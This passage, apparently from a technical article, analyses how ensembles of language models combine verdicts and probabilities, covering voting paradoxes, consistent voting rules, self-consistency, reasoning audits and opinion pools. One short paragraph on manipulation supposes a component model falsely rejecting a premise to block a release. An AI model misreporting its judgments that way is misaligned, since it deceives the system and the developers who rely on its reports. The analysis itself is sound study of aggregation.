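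In the software-update example $k$ is 4, so a statement needs more than 3/4 of the votes, which with three models means all three. The denial of R passes, while P, Q and S, with two votes each, remain undecided, as do their denials. The ensemble withholds the update, but its output doesn't identify what is wrong with it. This seems a fair account of what the models agree on, but an engineer who wants to know what to fix must read the individual verdicts.

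In larger panels, a statement can pass without a unanimous vote. A panel of five needs four votes and a panel of nine needs seven. If five models vote and a different one rejects each premise, P, Q and S pass with four votes each. But only two models accept the release and three reject it, so neither R nor its denial passes. The ensemble has accepted the premises but not what follows from them. List and Pettit show that it can add the missing consequences and remain consistent, but it then releases an update that most of its models reject. It can never release an update that all of them reject, because fewer than a quarter of the models reject any one premise, so more than a quarter accept all three and therefore accept the release.

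The thresholds can also differ between statements. *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) establishes which combinations guarantee consistency. A sufficient condition follows from the reasoning above: within each minimally inconsistent set, the shares of dissent that the thresholds allow add up to no more than 1. A developer could require more than 90% support for each premise and, in return, let more than 30% of votes block the release. This suits decisions where a wrong release would do much more harm than a delay.

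A high threshold makes indecision more likely. List warns that small minorities can veto any judgment, and List and Pettit doubt that a group which acts only on broad agreement would get much done. More premises make the problem worse because they raise the threshold. If a release depended on 20 premises, the threshold would be 20/21, and any panel of 21 or fewer models would have to be unanimous.

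### How often majorities contradict themselves

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates the probability of a contradiction when a group votes separately on two premises, P and Q, and on a conclusion that is true exactly when both premises are. The contradiction occurs when a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and fewer than half of the voters accept both. The paper assumes that voters are independent and that the probabilities of accepting both premises, only P, only Q, and neither are the same for every voter. The headings of this table give those four probabilities in that order, as percentages.

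| Number of voters | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33, 1 | 49, 20, 20, 11 | 55, 20, 20, 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 31 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 1001 | 0.25 | nearly 1 | 0.74 | 0.001 |

In a large group, the shares of votes come close to the underlying chances. If a voter is more than 50% likely to accept each premise but less than 50% likely to accept both, the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the group grows. If any of these inequalities is reversed, it approaches 0. Very small differences in voters' chances can have a large effect on this probability. With 1,501 voters, it is 0.78 if each voter has a 49% chance of accepting both premises, and 0.22 if the chance is 51% (with the chance of accepting neither lowered to match).

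List then connected these chances to accuracy. Suppose each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability, better than 1/2, and makes independent errors on different premises. If at least one premise is false, a large group will almost certainly reject it, and no contradiction arises. If all $k$ premises are true, everything depends on whether the accuracy is above or below

$$\sqrt[k]{0.5}.$$

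Below this value the probability of a contradiction approaches 1, and above it the probability approaches 0. The critical accuracy is about 0.71 for two premises, 0.79 for three and 0.97 for twenty. A large panel of this type contradicts itself mainly when the conclusion is true, because most voters are right about each premise but fewer than half are right about all of them.

Most ensembles are small, so the limits for very large panels can mislead. Under the same assumptions, three models voting on the three premises of a sound update produce a contradiction about 21% of the time if their accuracy is 0.7. At an accuracy of 0.9, they still do so about 10% of the time, whereas a very large panel almost never would. If one of the premises is false, the rate at 0.9 falls below 1%. The pattern in the software-update example, where all three models reject the release, is much rarer. For a sound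 update, it occurs about 1.9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.9.

The risk of contradictions depends heavily on whether a voter's errors on different premises are independent. List points out that contradictions disappear in the extreme case where a voter who is right about one premise is right about all of them. There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study of three environmental proposals on California's 1990 ballot, in which fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen the winning combination. The study shows how few people may support a winning combination, but nobody voted on the combination as a whole.

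Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop the assumption that all voters have the same chances. In their model, an adversary chooses each voter's chances from a permitted range in order to make a contradiction as likely as possible, and then each vote is drawn independently. The analysis allows any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and any fixed thresholds. Under mild conditions, the probability of a contradiction among $n$ voters behaves in one of four ways:

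- It is 0 if no combination of votes produces a contradiction.
- It shrinks exponentially with $n$ if the adversary cannot bring the average voter's chances to a point where the vote contradicts itself or a tie could tip it into doing so.
- It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the adversary can do this but the conclusion merely repeats or negates a single premise, with a matching threshold.
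- Otherwise it stays above some fixed positive value however many voters there are.

For instance, if every voter has a 64% to 70% chance of accepting both of two premises, contradictions soon become negligible as voters are added. If the adversary can choose between equal chances for all four opinions and a mixture like the second column of the table, contradictions never become negligible, even if the adversary tries to prevent them. When a conclusion really depends on several premises, adding voters therefore either removes the problem quickly or does not remove it at all. Liu and Xia tested the theorem on simulated votes and note that a lack of data has held back empirical work.

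### Ensembles of similar models

Both analyses assume that chance affects each vote independently, which is a poor description of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models that grade other models' answers carried about as much information as two independent voters. Repeated answers from one model can be even more alike. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 and uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated ones are worth:

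$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes. At a correlation of 0.53, nine answers are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and no number of answers is worth more than 1.9.

The formula describes how much the vote count on one question varies, but a contradiction depends on how opinions on several questions combine, so looking up 1.7 voters in List's table would be a mistake. Perfect copies always agree, so their majority is as consistent as each copy. Repeated answers from one model, however, are correlated because some questions are harder than others. The answers to any particular question are still independent draws, so List's result applies to each case separately.

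Suppose that, for one update, a model accepts each premise in 70% of its answers, independently of the others. It accepts all three in only 34%. A vote among three answers contradicts itself about 21% of the time, and a vote among a hundred or so nearly always does. For another update, the same model may accept all three premises together in 70% of its answers, and a large vote will almost never contradict itself. Drawing more answers only makes it clearer which type of update it is. In effect, the vote applies an acceptance threshold of 1/2 to the frequencies of the model's answers, so it is subject to the lottery paradox.

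These figures also assume that each answer covers all the statements and is consistent. A developer who asks about each premise in a separate call can't assume this. List restricts the calculations to consistent voters because inconsistent ones would make contradictions more likely.

Some similarities between models do remove the risk. List describes a condition called unidimensional alignment, in which the voters can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of voters is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle voter on every statement, and is consistent because that voter is. Three copies of a model satisfy this condition if they assign the same probabilities to the premises but use different acceptance thresholds, because the stricter copies accept only premises that the more lenient ones also accept.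 Models A, B and C do not satisfy it, because each found a different fault. Models with different evidence are more useful to an ensemble than copies with different thresholds, but they are also more likely to produce a contradictory vote.

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of how often majority votes among language models violate logical coherence. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) distinguishes accuracy, dependence and logical coherence as separate standards for collective decisions, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures the first two. A developer could measure coherence from a system's own records if they include every model's verdict on each premise and on the conclusion. Many systems store only the final votes, which are not enough to detect a contradiction.

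## Voting rules that always give a consistent result

No voting method can meet all four conditions in List and Pettit's theorem, but many methods give up one or two of them. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, argues that results like this leave a choice among many imperfect rules rather than making aggregation impossible. The choice among consistent rules can determine whether the software update is released and, if it is withheld, which fault is given as the reason.

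### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based rule takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. P, Q and S each pass two to one, so the ensemble releases the update. The rule ignores the votes on R, so they cannot make the result inconsistent.

The US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* had a similar structure. The Court had to revise a trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, points out that under a premise-based reading only a minority of the judges would draw the final inference themselves, whereas in the software update example no model draws it.

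The premise-based rule gives up systematicity, since a vote of two to one settles P while a vote of three to none against R is ignored. Its result also depends on how the developer divides the question. Suppose the developer merges Q and S into a single premise, "the update is safe to install". Only model C accepts both parts, so the merged premise fails two to one and the ensemble withholds the update, even though the models' judgments are unchanged. The premises must also be logically independent, or the votes on them can produce a contradiction before the ensemble reaches the conclusion.

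The conclusion-based rule takes a vote on R alone. It rejects the release three to none but leaves P, Q and S undecided. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, set this rule aside because its output is incomplete. This incompleteness means the rule does not fully satisfy collective rationality. The rule also violates systematicity, because two votes out of three would settle R but leave a premise undecided. The lack of verdicts on the premises matters mainly for rejections. If a majority accepts the release, every model in that majority accepts all three premises, so the premises would have passed as well.

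Porello proposes keeping majority voting and changing the logic to one with two kinds of "and". One allows different groups of voters to support the different parts, while the other requires a single group to support all of them. If the release rule uses the stricter "and", separate majorities for P, Q and S do not imply a release, so rejecting R no longer contradicts them. Porello proves that majority voting preserves consistency for certain fragments of such logics. The stricter "and" is a serious drawback for a system meant to pool evidence, because the system could not combine one component's finding that a patient takes a drug with another's finding that the patient has kidney disease.

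### Taking the questions in order

Under a sequential rule, a group votes on the statements one at a time. If earlier results already settle a statement, the group adopts what follows from them and ignores the vote on that statement. The political party that voted on taxes in January and on defence in June would follow this rule if it let those two decisions settle the question of spending cuts in September.

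For the software update, the results for the first three statements always override the majority vote on the last one. If the order is P, Q, S, R, the ensemble accepts the premises and must release the update. If the order is R, P, Q, S, it rejects the release and accepts P and Q, so it must conclude that the update is not reversible, although two of the three models voted that it is. Of the 24 possible orders, six lead to a release. The other 18 withhold the update, and P, Q and S are each rejected in six of them.

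The rule gives up systematicity, and whoever sets the order can strongly influence the result. One remedy is the ranked agenda rule, which Slavkovik covers. It takes the statements in order from most to least support. The denial of R comes first with three votes, so the ensemble withholds the update. But P, Q and S have two votes each, so the reason the ensemble gives still depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

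### Choosing a complete set of answers

The distance-based rule considers every consistent set of answers and picks the one that requires the fewest changes to what the components said. The usual measure is the Hamming distance $H$, the number of statements on which two sets of answers differ. With the models' answer sets written as $J_1, \dots, J_n$, the rule picks a consistent set $J$ that minimises

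$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(J, J_i).$$

The three premises can be true or false in eight combinations, and each combination determines R.

| Set of answers | Changes for A | Changes for B | Changes for C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All premises hold, release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Model A's answers | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B's answers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model C's answers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Only P holds, no release | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
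| Only Q holds, no release | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Only S holds, no release | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| No premise holds, no release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The models' own answer sets tie for first place. All three lead to withholding the update, so the tie affects only the reason given. The developer could break the tie at random or always in favour of one model, though favouring one model would violate anonymity. If the system only needs a decision on whether to release, the developer can leave the tie unbroken.

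Overruling a two-to-one majority adds one change to the total, while overruling a unanimous vote adds three, so the rule overrules a premise and keeps the verdict on R. This result depends on counting changes to R as well as changes to the premises. If only changes to the premises counted, releasing the update would take three changes and adopting any one model's answers would take four, so the ensemble would release it. The ensemble releases the update whenever a change to R counts for less than a third of a change to a premise. Whether R should count fully is debatable, since each model derived its answer on R from its answers on the premises.

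A simpler approach is to adopt one component's whole answer, which is consistent as long as that component is. For example, always using model A violates anonymity but satisfies the other three conditions. The ensemble could instead return the complete answer set that the most components submitted, which Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule. This rule violates systematicity, and it works poorly on long lists of questions because complete answer sets rarely match. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question 68% of the time. They agree on all of three such questions 31% of the time, and on all of twenty about once in 2,200 attempts.

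The ensemble can also pick the component whose answers differ least in total from the other components' answers. With three components, the total number of changes is at most a third above the minimum, and with any number of components it is less than double the minimum. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The distance between two components is at most the sum of their distances to the answer set that achieves the minimum, and averaging over all the components gives the bound.

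| Rule | Result for the software update | Condition given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premise-based | Release | Systematicity |
| Conclusion-based | No release, no reason | Completeness and systematicity |
| Sequential | Release only if R comes last | Systematicity |
| Distance-based | No release, three tied reasons | Systematicity |
| Most common complete answer | No release, three tied reasons | Systematicity |
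| Always model A | No release because S is false | Anonymity |

### How often the rules are right

Suppose each of the three models judges each premise correctly with probability 0.8, and all these judgments are independent. A majority vote on one premise is right if all three models are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If all three premises are true, the premise-based rule is right when all three votes are, which has a probability of $0.896^3$, or about 0.72. For the conclusion-based rule, each model accepts the release only if it is right about every premise, with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. A majority of the models does so with probability

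$$0.512^3 + 3 \times 0.512^2 \times 0.488 \approx 0.52.$$

Now suppose exactly one premise is false. The premise-based rule wrongly releases the update if it gets the two true premises right and the false one wrong, with probability $0.896^2 \times 0.104 \approx 0.083$. A single model makes the same mistake with probability $0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.128$, and a majority of the models with probability

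$$0.128^3 + 3 \times 0.128^2 \times 0.872 \approx 0.045.$$

The premise-based rule is therefore right about 92% of the time and the conclusion-based rule about 96%.

| Rule | Right if all premises are true | Right if exactly one is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premise-based | 72% | 92% |
| Conclusion-based | 52% | 96% |
| Distance-based, depending on ties | 52% to 71% | 92% to 96% |
| Always model A | 51% | 87% |

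The conclusion-based rule is cautious because a mistake about any premise of a sound update makes a model's verdict no. Switching to the premise-based rule adds 20 correct releases per hundred sound updates and about four wrong releases per hundred updates with one fault. If both kinds of update are equally common, the conclusion-based rule is better only when a wrong release is more than about five times as bad as withholding a sound update.

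*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) proves a general version of this result for two premises. It assumes that voters are independent and equally accurate, and it measures wrong acceptances in the worst case, where exactly one premise is false. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally serious, the premise-based rule is better for every odd number of voters above one and every accuracy above 1/2. With three voters, the conclusion-based rule becomes better when wrong acceptances get a share of the total weight on the two errors that is greater than the voters' accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.8, a wrong acceptance would have to count as more than four times as bad as a wrong rejection.

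They also introduce a compromise, which accepts the conclusion if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. Suppose three of seven voters accept both premises, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. The compromise accepts the conclusion, because three voters accept both premises and only two reject each one, while the conclusion-based rule rejects it four to three. With three or five voters, the compromise always agrees with the conclusion-based rule.

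Adding voters improves the premise-based rule faster than the conclusion-based rule. With three premises and 101 independent models at an accuracy of 0.8, the premise-based rule almost always releases a sound update, compared with about 60% of the time for the conclusion-based rule. The two rules would always agree if the models were copies of one another, so switching rules helps less than these figures suggest when models share mistakes.

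The particular votes in the software-update example make a weak case for a release. Suppose each premise was as likely to be true as false before the models voted. A two-to-one vote then raises its probability to 0.8, and the probability that all three premises hold is 0.512. The unanimous vote against R does not lower this probability, because each model derived its verdict on R from its votes on the premises. Releasing an update that no model endorsed would therefore be right about half the time, which is hardly good enough if a faulty release is expensive. If the models had additional evidence about the update as a whole, their rejection of R would be separate evidence against releasing it.

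A correct verdict can also rest on incorrect reasons. If only S is false, the premise-based rule correctly withholds the update in about 92% of cases, but it gets all three premises right in only 72%. In the other 20%, it withholds the update but is wrong about at least one premise, so an engineer may try to repair something that works. Individual models make this mistake more often. A model correctly rejects the update in about 87% of cases but gets all three premises right in only about 51%, so about 41% of its correct rejections include an error about a premise. A developer who evaluates an ensemble only on its final verdicts won't notice these errors.

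### Computation and manipulation

Endriss and colleagues show that the running time of the premise-based rule grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the distance-based rule is complete for a class called parallel access to NP. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Parallel access to NP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can submit one batch of questions about NP problems and get all the answers at once. "Complete" means that the distance-based rule is as hard as any problem in this class, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it unless every problem in NP also has one.

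Trying every combination is easy for three premises, which have eight, and still practical for twenty, which have about a million, but a hundred independent premises have about $10^{30}$. However, the result concerns the worst case over all possible logical connections, and the release rule is much easier. If all the premises pass and R fails, the program only has to compare the majority against R with the smallest majority for a premise. Slavkovik also notes that many logical problems are hard to compute in theory but have good optimisation methods. A developer should therefore check how complicated the connections are before choosing the distance-based rule.

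The rules also differ in how easily a component can influence the result by misreporting its views. Suppose the ensemble uses the premise-based rule and model A's only aim is to block the release. All three premises pass if A reports honestly, but if A falsely rejects P, that premise fails two to one and the ensemble withholds the update.

Dietrich and List prove that a rule that works for every set of consistent answers can prevent this type of manipulation only if it decides each issue solely from the answers to that issue. The rule must also keep its result when another voter switches to that result. When three or more issues constrain one another, no such rule is also consistent, anonymous and neutral between any two answer sets that divide the group. Rules that decide each issue separately and resist manipulation, such as the median, can therefore give inconsistent results.

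Endriss and colleagues show that finding a successful manipulation of the premise-based rule is NP-complete in general, but this offers no protection in a case as small as the software update. Strategic voting poses little risk to an ensemble of models that simply report their findings. The risk is greater if the components belong to competing companies, or if a developer trains each one to make a particular conclusion win.

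### Voting over sampled answers

Many systems ask one language model the same question several times and return the most common final answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes this method, known as self-consistency, as standard practice for reasoning tasks. It is a conclusion-based rule, since the program extracts the final answer from each response and ignores the steps that led to it. Despite its name, the method therefore doesn't check whether the reasoning is consistent. A response that gets every step right except the last one doesn't count as a vote for the correct answer.

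However, the 52% figure for the conclusion-based rule is too low for many of these questions. In a yes-or-no decision about a sound update, every mistake leads to the same wrong verdict, but different mistakes in a calculation often lead to different numbers, and the correct answer only has to be more common than any other. If three responses are each right with probability 0.512, no two wrong answers coincide, and ties are broken at random, the vote is right about 64% of the time.

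Sakai and colleagues tested whether majority voting could be improved by using information it discards. They took 128 responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and divided the responses to each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer. In their alternative to majority voting, a group whose responses disagreed with each other kept less weight for its own answer and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning.

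| Method | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Best single group | 35.8% |
| Majority vote of the groups | 40.7% |
| Passing on weight | 42.2% |
| At least one group was right | 44.7% |

Passing on weight closed more than a third of the gap between majority voting and the best possible choice among the groups' answers. Sakai and colleagues attribute the whole gain to how much weight each group kept. Their method measures how similar two pieces of reasoning are without checking whether either is correct, so it remains a weighted vote on conclusions.

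### Auditing the point of disagreement

A system that applies a premise-based rule to free-form reasoning must first match corresponding steps across responses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, do this with a program called AgentAuditor. It splits each response into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches where the responses diverge. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. The program follows that branch to the next disagreement.

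In one example, three agents work out how many pizzas to buy for a group of friends. One adds up slices from pizzas that are cut into different numbers of pieces, and another counts a person who isn't supposed to eat, so both get the wrong total. Comparing the steps where the responses diverge exposes both errors, whereas comparing the final totals only shows that they differ.

The main experiments used small models from the Llama and Qwen families, usually with three agents and three rounds. Yang and colleagues kept the agents' responses but replaced the final vote with the audit. This raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A judge model that read the complete responses did no better than majority voting overall.

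The audit helped most when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found the correct answer in 65% of these cases, while the ordinary judge found it in 7%. When the majority was right, the audit kept the correct answer 97% of the time. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge, because the auditor did not have to read every response in full.

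Part of the gain came from training the auditor on problems with known answers, using examples chosen so that a branch's popularity did not reveal whether it was correct. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, majority voting scored 29.8%, an untrained auditor 32.3% and a trained one 34.2%. The gains were smaller with better models. On the school mathematics problems, they were between 3.3 and 4.1 points for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but at most 0.7 points for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results suggest that voting on final answers wastes information, but they are weaker evidence that frontier models would benefit much from this program.

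An audit of this type checks premises but still returns an answer that one of the agents gave. It cannot combine one agent's correct first step with another's correct second step to reach a conclusion that neither agent gave. The audit could not correct 83% of the majority's errors on MuSiQue, because no agent had the right answer. It also could not release the software update, because all three models give the same final answer. Only a rule that derives a new conclusion from the accepted premises could release it, whether or not that is the right decision.

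The order of the audit also matters, as it does for any sequential rule. If the auditor picks the wrong branch early, the program may never reach the correct answer. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the program keep several plausible branches open. Accuracy fell when they removed this option.

### Outvoting the judge who noticed a conflict

A vote on verdicts can also suppress a warning. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), language models judged factual claims from evidence that human annotators had collected. They could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. The dataset's label was "conflicting" for 150 of the 285 claims in the sample. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini decided by majority vote.

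The panel wrongly returned a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. One of these was missing a judge's vote. In 14 of the other 27, all three judges made the same one-sided choice, and in 13 the majority outvoted a judge who had declined to take a side. Almost half of these errors therefore arose in the vote.

Xu also tried a rule under which a single vote for "conflicting" blocks a one-sided verdict. Errors on conflicting claims fell from 28 to 15, but the panel's correct verdicts on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence also fell, from 78 to 67. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unjustified verdict does compared with an unnecessary warning.

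The labels are uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one classified three as cases where the conflict should stand, and the other classified two different claims that way. The experiment reliably shows that majority voting removed dissenting verdicts, but not that every dissenting judge was right.

Having the judges assess the evidence piece by piece and deriving the verdict from the results can be less accurate than having them vote on the verdict directly. Xu tested a version of this with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which divided each claim into smaller claims and classified the evidence for each. A fixed rule then produced the overall verdict. On the claims with one-sided evidence, accuracy was only 39%, compared with 78% for the panel's vote. The fixed rule could not account for how important each smaller claim was to the main one. The software update avoids this problem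 because the company has stated exactly how the premises determine the conclusion, which is rarely possible for questions about evidence.

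## Averaging the components' probabilities

A majority vote counts a No the same whether the component gave Yes a probability of 0.45 or 0.02. An ensemble can keep this difference if its components report probabilities and an opinion pool merges them into one distribution.

### The linear and the logarithmic pool

Let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be the components' distributions over the same possible outcomes, and let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be non-negative weights that sum to 1. The linear pool gives each outcome $o$ the weighted average of its probabilities:

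$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i P_i(o).$$

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and divides by a constant $Z$ that makes the results sum to 1:

$$P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(o)^{w_i}.$$

Suppose the two parcel models, which gave Friday delivery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, get equal weights. The linear pool gives 0.55. For the logarithmic pool, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2}$ is about 0.424 and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8}$ is about 0.283, and dividing the first by their sum gives 0.6. It is quicker to use odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The models' odds are 9 and 1/4, and their geometric mean is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6.

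If any component with a positive weight gives an outcome a probability of 0, the logarithmic pool does too, so each of these components has a veto. The linear pool has no vetoes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) points out that drawing an outcome from a linear pool is equivalent to picking one component at random and drawing the outcome from its distribution alone.

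The equally weighted average is the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017). *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that most applications in economic forecasting still focus on the linear pool.

### Why the average is coherent

A linear pool of coherent distributions is coherent. If A and B cannot both be true, each component gives "A or B" the sum of its probabilities for A and B. The average of these sums equals the sum of the averages, so the pool's probability for "A or B" is also the sum of its probabilities for A and B. The logarithmic pool is coherent because it assigns probabilities to complete outcomes and rescales them to sum to 1.

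If models A, B and C in the software-update example are each certain of their verdicts, the linear pool gives probability 2/3 to each of P, Q and S, and 0 to R. These coherent probabilities match those of the single model whose outputs contradicted each other only after it applied a threshold of 0.6. The logarithmic pool is undefined here, because each combination of premises gets probability 0 from at least one model.

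*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses a theorem that, when there are more than two possible worlds, only linear pools satisfy two conditions. The pooled probability of a statement must depend only on the components' probabilities for that statement, and if all components have the same distribution, the pool must adopt it. Judging each statement separately is therefore much less restrictive for probabilities than for verdicts, where it left little besides copying one voter. The difference arises because an average can be 2/3, but a vote has to turn 2/3 into yes or no.

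The theorem also requires each component to have the same weight for every statement, which is inconvenient when components have different specialities. Suppose one model is an expert on Thursday deliveries and gives Thursday, Friday and Saturday probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Another is an expert on Friday deliveries and gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the system gives each model full weight on its own day, the probabilities for Thursday and Friday alone add up to 1.2.

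### Loss of calibration

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) state in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of the forecasts have positive weight.

For example, suppose a statement is true in half of all cases, and two models each receive a separate clue about whether it is true. Each clue is correct 70% of the time, independently of the other. Each model outputs a probability of 0.7 if its clue indicates that the statement is true and 0.3 if it indicates that the statement is false, so both models are calibrated.

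| Reports | Share of cases | Linear pool | Statement is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0.7 | 29% | 0.7 | 84% |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 42% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.3 | 29% | 0.3 | 16% |

The pool is too cautious when the models agree, because two clues that point the same way are stronger evidence than one.

A short calculation shows that this is no accident. Let $Y$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the forecasts, and let $E$ stand for the average over all cases. If $p_1$ is calibrated, then $E[Y p_1] = E[p_1^2]$, since the statement is true in a share $p_1$ of the cases with that forecast. The same holds for $p_2$. For the pool $\bar p = w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$, it follows that

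$$E[Y \bar p] - E[\bar p^2] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1 - p_2)^2].$$

If the pool were calibrated, the left side would be 0, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always coincide. A positive value means that the true frequencies vary more than the pooled probabilities do, so the pool is too cautious on the whole.

Ranjan and Gneiting's repair is to pass the average through an adjustable curve:

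$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i p_i\right).$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in a shape that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. If both are 3, the curve is $10x^3 - 15x^4 + 6x^5$, which turns 0.7 into about 0.84, turns 0.3 into about 0.16 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. These changes are almost exactly the correction required for the two models in the table. A developer has to fit the weights and the curve to past outcomes, so they can't use this method for a new ensemble that has none.

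Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extend the result to forecasts of numerical quantities, where averaging calibrated distributions produces one that is too spread out. They tested the repair on eight two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, fitting the pools on 500 days and testing them on 559 later days. They measured accuracy by the average logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the observed temperature, so higher scores are better.

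| Forecast | Score | Typical spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single forecast | −2.041 | 2.00°C |
| Linear pool | −2.010 | 2.15°C |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.960 | 1.77°C |

The linear pool beat each individual forecast even though it was badly calibrated, so the theorem is a reason to correct an average rather than to avoid averaging. Components are also often overconfident, and averaging then offsets some of their error by making the combined forecast less confident. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains why the linear pool works well in practice.

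Applying the repair to each statement separately can make the probabilities incoherent. Suppose a pool gives Thursday, Friday and Saturday 1/3 each. The curve with both parameters at 3 turns each 1/3 into about 0.21, so the three probabilities add up to only 0.63. Gneiting and Ranjan avoid this for temperatures by transforming the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the temperature is at most each value. There is no obvious equivalent for outcomes without a natural order, such as the possible causes of a fault.

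### Independence and the order of updating

Suppose two components each treat X and Y as independent. One gives each claim a probability of 0.9, and so gives 0.81 to both being true. The other gives each 0.1, and so gives 0.01 to both. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.5 to X, 0.5 to Y and 0.41 to both, whereas the last figure would be 0.25 if X and Y were independent in the pool. Learning that X is true would not change either component's probability for Y, but it would raise the pool's from 0.5 to 0.82.

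This can be reasonable if the system doesn't know which component to trust, because the truth of X is then evidence for the first one, which also expects Y. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should preserve every independence its members agree on, since some are accidental. They find it more plausible to preserve those that reflect how causes are connected. Either way, it would be a mistake for a developer to store only the two pooled probabilities and multiply them later, because that would give 0.25 where the pool gives 0.41.

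The logarithmic pool gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 in this example. Pennock and Wellman (2013) explain in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* that it always preserves independence when there are only two events, but can fail to when a third event depends on both.

For instance, suppose two models agree that rain and a strike each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, and that a parcel has a 50% chance of being late unless both happen. If both happen, one model puts the chance of a delay at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The logarithmic pool lowers the probability of cases where the models disagree, so it gives rain and a strike together only 0.17, although both models gave 0.25. It also lowers the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.44, and rain and the strike are no longer independent. The disagreement about the parcel causes the change in the probability of rain, which would have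 stayed at 0.5 if the developer had left the parcel out of the calculation.

The linear pool avoids this problem because it gives the same probability for rain whether the system pools the complete distributions or only the forecasts of rain. The logarithmic pool's advantage is that it commutes with updating. If all the components receive the same new information, the system gets the same result whether it updates the components and then pools them or pools them and then updates the pooled distribution.

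The linear pool fails this test in the earlier example. If the components update on X before pooling, their probabilities for Y are still 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. If the system pools first and then updates on X, it gets 0.82. The two orders give the same result only if the system also changes the weights. The first component gave X nine times the probability that the second did, so its weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new average is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Pennock and Wellman cite a proof by Christian Genest that no pool can have both advantages if it keeps any distribution that all the components share and does not just copy one component.

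### When the answer lies outside every component's view

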